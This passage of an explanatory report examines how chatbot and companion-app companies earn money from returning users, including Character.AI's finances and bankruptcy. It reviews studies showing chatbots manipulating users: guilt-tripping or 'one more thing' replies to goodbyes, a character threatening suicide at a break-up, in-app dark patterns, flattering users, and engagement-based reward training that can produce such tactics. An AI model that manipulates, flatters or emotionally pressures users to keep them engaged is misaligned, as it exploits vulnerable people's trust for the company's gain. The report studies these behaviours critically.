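It is much less clear how long clients actually stay. Teladoc publishes the average number of people paying for BetterHelp, which was about 400,000 in 2024. That average could mean strong retention, with the same 400,000 people paying all year, or high churn, with 1.2 million people paying for four months each. Neither pattern would show whether clients left because they were better, disappointed or short of money.

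Both companies have been moving away from subscriptions. Talkspace now earns most of its revenue from insurers and employers, and Teladoc bought UpLift in 2025 so that BetterHelp's clients could use their insurance. Insurers generally pay for each session, so the company earns nothing from an insured client who stops attending. Like a private therapist, it gains instead from sessions that the client attends but may not need.

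Even under a subscription, the cost of paying a human therapist limits how much use the company wants to encourage. In the example, each extra session costs the company $40, or half of Ruth's weekly payment, while an extra chatbot message may cost less than a cent. The therapist still has a professional duty to tell Ruth when she no longer needs therapy, but the company keeps charging her until she cancels.

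## How do chatbot companies earn money from returning users?

A chatbot company can earn money from Ruth's return visits in at least five ways, and most companies combine several of them.

| Source of income | What brings in more money |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | More renewals, even by people who no longer open the app |
| In-app purchases | More visits in which the user buys something |
| Advertising | More minutes and more visits |
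| Contracts with employers and health systems | More people covered and more contracts renewed |
| Conversations as training data | More messages, if they lead to a better product or a buyer for the data |

None of these ways of earning money depends on a result, such as Ruth sleeping through the night. An employer or health system could agree in its contract to pay for results, but often it pays by capitation, a fixed sum for each person covered. The company then needs enough people to use the service for the customer to renew, and gains nothing from further use.

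Companies that offer general assistants have another group of customers, mostly software developers, who pay based on how much text the model processes. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's model may therefore pay for every message while charging its own users by the month.

### Users, revenue and time spent

AI companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Individual companies rarely publish their accounts, but Character.AI had to disclose much of its finances when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) describes the sworn declaration of the company's chief executive, Colin Adams.

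| App | Monthly users | Revenue | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (August 2026) | 12 million | $5.3 million a month | $0.44 |
| Chai | Over 10 million | About $40 million a year | $0.33 or less |
| Replika | About 2 million | $24 million to $30 million a year | $1.00 to $1.25 |
| Talkie, with its Chinese version Xingye (January to September 2025) | About 20 million | About $19 million in nine months | $0.10 |

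The Talkie figures come from the stock market prospectus of its owner, the Chinese company MiniMax. The Chai and Replika figures are rougher estimates by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* and *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*. The Replika estimate is also about two years old.

Replika earns more per user than Character.AI because it asks for money earlier. According to Sacra, Replika's subscription unlocks voice calls, relationship modes and coping tools, while Character.AI gives away its basic chat and charges for conveniences such as faster replies. Replika therefore attracts fewer people, but a larger share of them pay. Reuters reported in 2023 that about 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users, or one in eight, were subscribers.

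Character.AI took in $2.8 million from subscriptions in August 2026. That would take about 280,000 subscribers at the monthly price of $9.99, or 350,000 if they all had the cheaper annual plan, so 2% to 3% of its users were paying. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or between 5% and 6%.

People spend a lot of time on companion apps. Adams put the average for Character.AI's active users at about 120 minutes a day. An earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had given a figure of 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reported Anand's figure and compared it with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram.

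The average could have risen from 80 to 120 minutes without anyone using the app more. Over the same period, the number of monthly users fell from 20 million to 12 million, and the average would have risen if the lightest users left first. If both averages cover all monthly users, the total time spent on the app fell by about 10%. The company began to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats in October 2025, and Rijo points out that the new figures could date from before or after that change.

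Character.AI earned an average of 44 cents a month from each user. At an average of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, that is less than one cent an hour, compared with the $150 Ruth's therapist earns for a single session. The hourly figure may be a few cents if the two-hour average counts only people who opened the app that day.

Companies rarely publish their churn rate, the share of customers who leave. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app developers, reported in 2026 that AI apps of all kinds kept about 21% of their annual subscribers after a year, compared with about 31% for other apps. Many people apparently try an AI app and drop it, so even a small improvement in renewals could be worth a lot.

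### Subscribers who forget to cancel

Some renewals come from people who have stopped using the service and not noticed they are still paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, measures how much this is worth to sellers, using records from a large payment card network for ten popular subscription services. None of the ten was a chatbot.

The researchers studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The automatic payment fails, and the customer has to enter the new card number to keep the subscription. Cancellations jumped in the months when this happened. If customers reconsidered their subscriptions every month, they would have been no more likely to cancel in those months than in any others. The researchers estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with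 what they would have earned from fully attentive customers.

Idle subscribers are the most profitable, so a chatbot company has a reason to leave them alone. An email inviting them back might revive their interest, but it might also remind them to cancel. Emailing free users doesn't carry this risk because they have no subscription to cancel, and they may see advertisements if they return.

The finding also makes retention figures harder to interpret, because satisfied and forgetful subscribers look the same in the payment records.

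### What heavy users cost

Heavy users can cost a chatbot company more than they pay. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it much more than expected. That July Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers and mentioned one person on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

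The heaviest users of general assistants are mostly programmers whose software agents run for hours. Someone who types messages about her divorce uses far less computing power, but companion apps also charge much less, and most of their users pay nothing.

Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS. That is about $7 million a month, or roughly 58 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. Sacra puts its traffic at more than a billion queries a day, so each query cost only about 0.02 cents, a tenth of the lowest cost in the earlier worked example of a subscriber's profit, but the average user sent about 2,500 a month. These figures are rough because the traffic may have changed during the year and a query may not be the same as a message.

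Advertising brought in $2.5 million in August, or about 21 cents for each user who didn't subscribe. Unless free users needed much less computing than average, the company was losing money on them, and longer conversations would have increased the loss.

A subscriber on the monthly plan brought Character.AI as much revenue as 47 free users. The company therefore had a strong reason to turn free users into subscribers, but little reason to want them to chat for longer unless longer chats led them to subscribe.

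*Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company tried to reduce its costs by setting tighter usage limits and moving users to cheaper models, and that it also showed them more advertisements. Sacra describes a technical improvement in January 2026 that halved the cost of processing text. Chai kept its costs down partly by using smaller models of its own.

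A usage limit shortens conversations, but it doesn't necessarily weaken a company's incentive to bring users back. A user who reaches a daily limit has a reason to return the next day, or to pay for a plan with a higher limit. A company can want users to return every day but write less on each visit.

### Why Character.AI failed

Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. The following year Google hired its founders and licensed its technology. By mid-2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding. It was taking in about $30 million a year and expected to reach an annual rate of $50 million by December, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

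It missed that target by a wide margin. Landymore reports revenue of $2.8 million in December 2025, which is a rate of about $34 million a year. The company had just restricted its under-18 users, which may explain part of the shortfall. Revenue had almost doubled by August 2026 but was still far below costs.

| Character.AI in 2026 | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August | $2.8 million |
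| Advertising revenue, August | $2.5 million |
| Computing, average for January to August | $7.0 million |
| Salaries, average for January to August | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss | $8 million to $9 million |

Subscriptions and advertising add up to the whole $5.3 million of August's revenue, so the in-app purchases the company introduced in early 2026 can't have earned much.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which gives a company court protection from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and lists high development costs as another reason for the filing.

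Several families had sued, alleging that the chatbots had led their teenage children to harm or kill themselves. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), states began to investigate after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 and identified possible violations of privacy and consumer protection law.

But the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted this in its filings. Computing and salaries alone averaged $9.5 million a month, while revenue in August was $5.3 million.

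Character.AI most likely went bankrupt because high running costs made it dependent on outside money, and its legal problems then cut off that money. Adams said that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. Losses alone don't explain the bankruptcy, since many AI companies lose money for years and survive because investors keep funding them.

Adams gave his account under oath, but he isn't a neutral witness. He replaced a manager who had left, and came from the firm that was to be the company's financial adviser in the bankruptcy. He wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the court, and a manager seeking approval for a quick sale has reason to stress that the business can't continue as it is. The amounts he gives are probably more reliable than his explanation of them.

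The same two hours of use a day might have been profitable with cheaper models or a larger share of subscribers. Revenue was growing quickly, and advertising had started only in mid-2025. The lawsuits were partly about the attachment that kept people on the app, so if the families are right, the company's most devoted users brought legal liability as well as income.

### What a buyer pays for

In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters. It later offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, but the offer did not include running the app. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI warned users that it would close the app if no suitable buyer appeared. Meanwhile, it billed subscribers as usual.

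Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the first offer for the app itself was $10 million. It came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm set up one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, 2026. The bid equals about six months of revenue at the August rate. That is a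 low price for an app with 12 million monthly users, but the buyer also takes on a business that loses more than it earns.

Character.AI was selling its users' conversations along with the app. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, lists AI models, training datasets and private chats among the assets for sale. In some of the chats, people discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. When the Consumer Federation of America tested the five most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, all five said the conversation was confidential.

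Attorneys general from 42 states and territories objected to the sale. They noted that the company had told users it did not sell personal information for money, and that nothing in the contract limited what the buyer could do with the chats. According to Constantin, there are more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

The company replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the app so that people could keep their characters and histories, and that accounts of users under 18 would not move.

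That reply also explains why old conversations are valuable even if nobody trains a model on them. Ruth is less likely to leave a companion that remembers two years of her life for a rival that knows nothing about her. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $32 million was for the chat histories, because the price also covers the brand, the apps and the models.

### Stated aims and internal targets

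OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it judges ChatGPT's success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

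This fits a subscription business, which earns money from renewals rather than minutes of use. Return visits are also a reasonable measure of usefulness for many tasks. Someone who comes back every day for help with spreadsheets is probably getting it. Return visits are a much worse measure for Ruth's midnight conversations. She might come back because they help her sleep, or because she can no longer sleep without them.

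OpenAI's business model changed soon afterwards. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced that OpenAI would test advertisements for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and the test began in February. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers, and that it would not optimise for time spent or show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and mental health.

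If OpenAI keeps that last promise, it earns no advertising money directly from a conversation about Ruth's anxiety. It could still gain indirectly if she gets into the habit of opening ChatGPT and later asks it to recommend a mattress. The promise about time spent is harder for outsiders to check, and advertising gives the company a financial reason to break it, which subscriptions alone did not.

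In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic earns its money mainly from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less revenue by refusing advertisements than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would. It left open the possibility of changing this policy and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

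Anthropic does not run advertisements, so it has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. But like any company that sells subscriptions, it loses income if a user recovers and cancels.

Journalists have found internal targets that were less restrained than the public statements. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, describes a message that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent to staff in October 2025. He warned of severe competitive pressure and said that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

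A target for daily users doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, which said the company tracked whether users returned daily. Staff could meet the target by attracting new people or making ChatGPT more useful. They could also meet it by making the chatbot more flattering or harder to stop using, and no one could tell from the number alone which they had done.

Meta, which earns almost all of its money from advertising, also tried to bring users back. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors who were helping to train Meta's customisable chatbots to message users first. A bot could write to someone within 14 days of a conversation if that person had sent it at least five messages, and the guidelines listed retention as one of the purposes. A therapist might also phone former clients, out of kindness or to find work, but would have to make each call personally,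 while Meta could message millions of people at almost no cost.

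## Do chatbots try to keep users from leaving?

Many companion apps try to keep users from leaving a conversation. In an audit, popular apps pressed users to stay in more than a third of their replies to goodbyes. Such replies lengthen conversations, but nobody has yet shown that they keep people subscribed, and the companies may not have intended them.

### What apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied goodbyes because a goodbye signals to an app that the user is about to leave. Only 11% to 20% of users say goodbye, depending on the data, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, the share rises to more than half after long conversations.

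The researchers held 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people then classified the chatbot's reply.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The share differs between versions of the paper. The latest version gives an average of 37.4%, excluding Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. With Flourish included, the share would be 31% of all 1,200 replies.

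About a third of the manipulative replies were complaints that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user for an answer. Most of the rest hinted at something the user would miss by leaving or described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

The researchers posed as users and left after a few messages, so the audit shows how the apps respond to new users. The apps might respond differently to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. Flourish suggests that a companion app doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving, but one app isn't enough to show that its purpose explains its behavior.

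### Eighty more seconds

To test the effects of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of these replies, and rated how much the reply would make them want to stop using the app.

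| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
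| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye. The often-quoted increase of "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages users sent after the hint, which averaged 3.6, compared with 0.23 after the plain goodbye. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. The hint kept users in the chat 82 seconds longer.

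The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, and tested which feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, probably because they wrote a short protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra use.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint again. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

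Politeness also helped keep people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or softened their exit in some other way. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, although the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

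These participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions rather than because they needed to leave. Some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the paid task. A plain goodbye also gives people nothing to answer, whereas almost anyone would reply to "one more thing", even from a friend. Without a seventh reply that asked an ordinary friendly question, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of any invitation to keep talking.

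How much people wanted to quit the app depended heavily on the chatbot's wording. Grabbing the user's arm and pleading made people want to quit the app more, while the hint, which kept them longest, had no detectable effect on their wish to quit. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. But those who read the hint rated it as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, so they noticed it to some degree. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a more recent summary of the research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who suspect manipulation.

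These ratings came from people who had read one message from an invented app. The study didn't track whether real users cancelled, so it can't show whether manipulative goodbyes raise or lower renewals, which matter far more to a subscription business than 82 seconds of chat.

Pleading may work better on people who are already attached to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that a chatbot's show of distress draws on the user's urge to give care as well as the wish to receive it, so leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. This theory, which nobody has tested yet, could explain why guilt had no effect after 15 minutes with Jessie but might have one after a year with a companion.

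### Rewards, levels and break-ups

A chatbot's words are only part of what might keep someone on an app. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the screens, prices and rewards around the conversation in Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. They followed the same script on each app, from first opening it to paying and cancelling. They recorded 276 "dark patterns" in the apps as they were in November 2025. They counted a design as a dark pattern if it benefited the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it.

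Many of these techniques were connected with payment. All five apps sold a virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some of it for opening the app each day, and Linky put the reward on the page that sells subscriptions. The same three apps had levels for the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Paradot told users that a character was forming memories of them, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to read those memories.

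The researchers also told each chatbot that they were going to cancel and delete the app. Nomi said "Wait, please don't go!" and that it would miss them. Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of an expressionless face.

One message per app is only anecdotal evidence, and companies of all kinds ask departing customers for a reason. The total of 276 is also hard to interpret, because an app with more screens has more to count. The researchers sometimes disagreed about whether common marketing, such as in-app advertisements, was manipulative. They evaluated what a new user would see and didn't measure how users responded, so they can't say whether daily rewards or relationship levels kept anyone from leaving.

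In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Six had ended the relationship. Participants described constant follow-up questions and declarations of need from their chatbots and, in some cases, jealousy or unwanted sexual messages.

Some of the accounts concern what happens when a user no longer needs help. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her wonder whether to keep it. When a man in a relationship with ChatGPT mentioned that he was tired of studying, the reply expressed a worry that he would stop talking to it when he was busy or "life starts getting better". A therapist who said this to Ruth would be admitting that they didn't want her to recover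 too completely.

When another woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. On another app, BIMOBIMO, a user's arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. But the woman who used Replika also recalled telling it that she would rather go out and meet people, and it agreed that this might be good for her.

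Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on social media and approached some who had already posted about their relationships, so dramatic stories may be overrepresented. Participants also chose which chats to share. The study shows that such replies occur, on general assistants as well as companion apps, but not how often. Interviews with users also can't support the researchers' conclusion that companies designed these systems to hold on to people, because that would require knowing how the companies built them.

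### How a plea can arise without an author

A chatbot can produce "please don't leave me" without anyone at the company writing it, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many lovers who plead and threaten. On some apps, users create the characters, and the character that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill character from a book. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the audit used popular characters that appeared on the screen, so differences between the apps may partly reflect which characters people like.

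A company can also give the chatbot a goal and let the model choose the wording. *CogManip* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by adding instructions to prioritise an outcome, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. With these instructions, the models tended to shift towards tactics that work on the user's emotions. Some of these shifts did not make users any less resistant, so such instructions don't always work.

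Training can produce the same behaviour without an instruction. Suppose a company wants longer conversations. It starts with records of past chats, in which the chatbot has answered similar messages in different ways because its replies are partly random. For each reply, the company records how many more messages the user sent. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that number from the reply, and adjusts the chatbot to make replies with high predicted numbers more likely.

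When thousands of users say goodbye to this chatbot, some of its replies will be plain farewells and a few will happen to include a hint such as "before you go". If users behave as they did in the experiment, a plain farewell leads to an average of 0.2 more messages and a hint leads to 3.6. The reward model then learns to score hints higher, and the chatbot uses them more often. This can happen even if the engineers asked only for longer conversations and never read any of the goodbyes.

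How well each tactic scores depends on what the company measures. If it counts messages in the same conversation, even grabbing the user's arm scores better than a plain farewell. If it counts how many people still use the app a month later, pleading and grabbing might score badly, assuming that people who say they want to quit actually do. The hint could score well on both measures.

A reward model can also learn to favour chatbot habits that accompany long conversations but don't cause them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. People with more free time may be more likely both to flirt and to chat for longer. A reward model trained on such conversations could still learn to favour romance.

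In 2023, Chai published an early paper on this subject, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Yet in the later audit of chatbots' replies to goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. Its models may have changed between the paper and the audit, but the result is a reason not to assume that rewarding engagement always produces chatbots that try to keep users from leaving.

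### Training on approval

Companies can train chatbots on what users like instead of how long they stay. Users or paid raters compare two replies and choose the better one, or give a single reply a thumbs up or down. A reward model learns to predict which replies they will approve of, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce more replies like those.

Suppose Ruth has written an angry email to her husband's lawyer and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot could call the email clear and strong, or it could suggest that she wait until morning. If people in her position tend to prefer the praise, training on their preferences makes the chatbot more likely to give it, even for emails that don't deserve it. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy."

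Flattery can lead to longer or more frequent conversations, even though nobody in this process asks for them. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

Approval is a better training target than time spent, because users at least have a say in what counts as good. But Ruth gives her thumbs up before she sends the email or hears back from the lawyer. Emotional support is a credence good, so she may never find out whether that kind of reply helped her. Training on approval therefore rewards replies that seem helpful at the time.

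### What is known of current practice

At least one developer still judges a chatbot mainly by how much people use it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers A/B tested every update, giving the new version to one group of users and the old version to another, then comparing the two groups' use. Their main measures of success were "breadth", how widely people engage with the chatbot, and "depth", the average use among those who engage at all. They also tracked other qualities, such as how often the chatbot wrongly refused a request.

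A/B testing can have the same effect as training on engagement, but more slowly. If an update happens to make the chatbot less likely to say goodbye, and people use it more as a result, the update passes the test. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't show that this happened, since an update can also raise use by making the chatbot funnier or better informed.

Much less is known about other companies. OpenAI's public statements and Meta's leaked guidelines show that both companies pay attention to whether users return, but they don't show whether return visits influence how the companies train their models. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users think companies make chatbots flattering on purpose to keep them engaged. These users could be right, but they have no special knowledge of how the models are trained.

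De Freitas and his colleagues did not determine whether the manipulative goodbyes came from training or from developers' instructions, or whether the designers knew how common they were. A company could measure how common they are on its own app by repeating the audit, which would take one employee a few days. The companies named in the study have had good reason to do this since it was publicized.

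### A therapist who says "not yet"

Suppose Ruth tells her therapist that she wants to stop, and the therapist asks whether she is leaving just as they reach something difficult. The therapist may be right to ask, because many clients leave too early. But the therapist may also be asking because Ruth's departure would leave an empty hour to fill, and Ruth can't tell which is the reason.

The therapist's remark could lead the client to pay $1,500 for ten more sessions, while the chatbot's hint in the experiment took less than a minute and a half of people's time. The client also has more reason to trust the therapist than a chatbot, because the therapist has training and a duty to stop treatment when it no longer helps.

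But the therapist makes the remark to one client at a time, while a change to a chatbot can reach millions of people on the same day. If one million people each stayed 82 seconds longer, they would spend almost 23,000 extra hours in the app in total.

A company can also learn which farewells keep users from leaving by trying two of them on 10,000 users each and comparing the results within days. A therapist may get a sense over the years of what persuades clients to stay, but has too few clients to be sure and can't say goodbye to the same client in two different ways.

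A therapist and a companion app can both use what Ruth has told them. A therapist who has listened to her for months knows which worry would make her hesitate to leave. An app can store every message and bring up an old detail at any moment. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt that her companion genuinely cared because it recalled such details. But companion apps often remember poorly. Rauh and colleagues quote a HiWaifu user who complained that the app lost track of the conversation.

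Only Ruth hears what her therapist says about leaving, and she may not remember the exact words. A chatbot's reply is in writing, and outsiders can send an app the same goodbye 200 times and see how it replies. They could hardly do this with a therapist, which is one reason the evidence on how chatbots respond to goodbyes is much more precise. But Ruth sees only her own conversation, so she doesn't know whether she is in a test group or what the app would have replied if the company had chosen another version.

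### Retention or good conversation?

Follow-up questions and warmth don't prove that anyone is trying to keep Ruth in the app. Good friends ask how the meeting with the lawyer went, and therapists ask questions as part of their work. A chatbot would be poor company if it answered "I'm having a terrible night" with two correct sentences about insomnia, even though that would take up less of her time.

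Some measurements of whether chatbots try to keep users from leaving are hard to interpret. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a test of how chatbots respond to people who seek companionship. They identified themes in 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots, then had language models write 368 messages based on those themes. In one message, the user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. The researchers sent the messages to four models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and had another model grade the replies.

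All four models deepened the bond with the user more often than they set boundaries, such as by suggesting that the user talk to other people. The difference was largest for Gemma-3 and smallest for Phi-4. Newer models may behave differently.

One label for deepening the bond was "retention", which the researchers defined as keeping the conversation going beyond what the user needed to know, for example with follow-up questions. But someone writing about grief may not need to know anything and may want a follow-up question. The label describes what a reply could do, not why the model produced it or whether the user stayed. Retention and flattery were more strongly associated than any other pair of labels, but the association was weak, so a chatbot that asks many questions doesn't necessarily flatter.

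The timing of a chatbot's questions would be a better clue than their number to whether it is trying to keep the user from leaving. Chen and Hiniker point out that loving partners don't end everything they say with a question. After one man in their study had told his chatbot companion he was feeling down, talked about it and felt better, it asked him to describe the feeling further, though it also offered to let him stay quiet. Concern for the user is a less convincing explanation if a chatbot asks as many questions after the user has solved the problem or said goodnight as it did before. Kaffee and colleagues found that the models they tested responded in much the same tone to casual friendship and to intense attachment, which suggests that the models did not adjust much to the person.

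An experiment could randomly give some users a chatbot that asks fewer follow-up questions for several weeks. Researchers would record how long people talked and ask them the next day whether the time was well spent. If the questions improve the conversation, people who get more of them should value the extra time. If the questions only prolong it, people will talk longer without being more satisfied, as happened with the hint after a goodbye. The next-day ratings wouldn't show whether people are better off months later, because people can enjoy a conversation that does them no good.

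Companies that run A/B tests could already have such results. If a version that asked fewer questions left users just as satisfied but led them to open the app less often, the company's choice between the two versions would be better evidence of its motives than transcripts.

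## Are people who use chatbots more better or worse off?

A conversation with a companion chatbot usually leaves people less lonely for a while. Over several weeks, extra conversations have mostly brought no lasting benefit, and in the largest trial they made people lonelier. Chatbots built to treat depression or anxiety have done better, but most people abandon mental health apps within two weeks.

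Extra treatment apparently brought no extra benefit in the Dutch institutions after the budget cuts. To find out whether the same is true of extra chatbot use, researchers have to change how much people use chatbots and see how they fare, not just compare heavy users with light users.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from one minute to almost 28. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that those who talked longest were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

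But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes only part of this problem, because participants can become lonelier during the study. If a participant's closest friend moves away after the study begins, she will probably talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier at the end, even if talking to it did her no harm.

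Surveys of Character.AI users have the same weakness. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users and found lower wellbeing among those who used it mainly for companionship, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. These users also tended to have fewer friends and relatives to rely on, which could explain both their lower wellbeing and their use of a chatbot for companionship. Across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, so why people use it seems to matter as well as how much.

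*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the follow-up had lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their wellbeing in the first survey. They also spent less time with other people, which accounted for much of the difference. But the researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatbots took the place of friends or people turned to chatbots after losing friends.

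The same survey gives some evidence that heavier users stay subscribed longer. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at first were more likely to be using it a year later. Whether they had used it for companionship made no difference. As with renewals, though, heavy use may not have caused them to stay.

### Relief after a conversation

Experiments show more clearly that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to different ways of spending 15 minutes and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

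| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

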